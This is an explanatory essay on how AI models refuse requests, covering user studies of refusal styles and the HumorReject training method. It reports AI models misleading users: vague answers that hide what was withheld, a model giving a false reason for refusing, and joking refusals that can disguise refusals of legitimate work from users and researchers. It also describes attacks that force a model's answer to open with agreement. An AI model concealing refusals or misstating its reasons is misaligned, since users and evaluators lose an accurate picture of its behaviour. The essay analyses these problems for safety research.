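In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people in the United States rated responses to requests that could be innocent or malicious. They rated a flat "I can't answer that" lowest. They rated refusals with a reason higher, particularly on transparency. The most popular kind of refusal was a vague answer that seemed cooperative but left out the useful details. It lowered people's opinions less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

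Developers shouldn't copy that last approach unchanged. The researchers say it creates an "illusion of compliance," because the response doesn't show that anything was withheld. A filmmaker who receives a vague speech may conclude that the model writes badly and spend an hour rewording the request. Participants also preferred full compliance to any refusal, even when they were playing someone with bad intentions, so their ratings are a poor guide to how a model should respond. It would be more honest to give the partial answer and say what is missing. The closest option in the study, openly declining and offering something related, was rated between the flat refusal and the vague answer.

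Models sometimes replace a joke with a gentler one instead of declining outright. Kim and colleagues found that when GPT-4o refused to write a Black person's joke about a White person, it offered a substitute joke nearly half the time and declined directly a quarter of the time. With the roles reversed, 63% of its refusals were direct. A substitute can be helpful, as long as the model labels it as a substitute.

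The reason a model gives should also be true. Claude's statement that it couldn't criticize any political leader was false, and the Oversight Board warns that models' explanations of their own behavior are unreliable in general. A model can reduce this problem by discussing the request instead of a supposed policy. The user can check and dispute a reason such as "This could make someone miss the election."

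If a model refuses because of a law, the Board wants companies to tell the user which country's law it is. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promises further transparency when it significantly changes a model's behavior, including because of local laws, but that is a weaker commitment than telling the user in the conversation.

A model that refuses should keep its reason short. *SpecEval* reproduces OpenAI guidance that refusals should be about a sentence long and "never" preachy. When the request is for satire, it is usually worth adding a sentence that offers an alternative, but not a lecture on the dangers of stereotypes.

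### Refusing with a joke

In *HumorReject*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer harmful requests with a harmless joke. When a user asked for bomb-making instructions, for example, the model gave a recipe for "Laughing Powder" made of tickles and giggles.

The purpose of answering with a joke was mainly technical. Many models have learned to be safe largely by starting their answers with a phrase such as "I cannot." If an attacker forces the answer to start with agreement instead, the model tends to go on to provide the harmful content. A joke can follow either opening, so the model's safety doesn't depend on those first words.

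The training used only 400 requests, half of them harmful and half ordinary. For each harmful request, the model learned to prefer a joke to a harmful answer. For each ordinary request, it learned to prefer a normal answer to a joke, so that it wouldn't joke about everything. These were the results for Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
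| Explicit refusals of 100 harmful requests | 96% | 2% |
| Safe answers to the same requests | 97% | 100% |
| Safe answers under attacks on the opening words (average of five) | 63.2% | 98.8% |
| Harmless requests that the model agreed to answer | 95.2% | 94.8% |

The improvement under attack is large, and a second small model improved even more, from 6.6% to 96.6%. The last row shows that the method didn't make the model noticeably more likely to refuse harmless requests, whereas one rival defense cut agreement to 72.4%. But the method didn't correct the model's existing false alarms. When Cui and colleagues tried the approach on six newer models, explicit refusals of harmful requests fell from 87% to 30% on average, but GPT-5.6 Luna still refused explicitly 82% of the time.

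Wu and colleagues measured whether the answers were safe and funny, but not whether users realized that the model had refused. Someone who asks how to make a bomb and gets a recipe for giggles will probably understand, but someone who asks for a comic speech by an extremist and gets a silly speech about squirrels may think it is the model's best attempt. Joking refusals are most confusing when the user wanted a joke. They could also hide refusals of legitimate requests from researchers. If a model answered half of all legitimate requests for satire with nonsense, a count of explicit refusals would miss those cases and make the model look more permissive than it is.

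A joke can also be the wrong response to the person asking. Someone who mentions suicide may be a comedian working on dark material, or may be in danger and could be badly hurt by a joke. Wu and colleagues say they tried to keep their training jokes from trivializing serious concerns, and they acknowledge that humor may not suit every culture. Cui and colleagues found that a joking refusal can itself contain an insult, which evaluators may miss if they check only whether the model carried out the harmful request.

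Developers might be able to keep the protection without misleading anyone by having the model deflect an attack with a joke while the application displays a separate notice that the request was declined. Wu and colleagues did not test this, and the application would have to recognize joking refusals reliably. If it worked, the filmmaker with the squirrel speech would at least know to explain the scene or try another tool.
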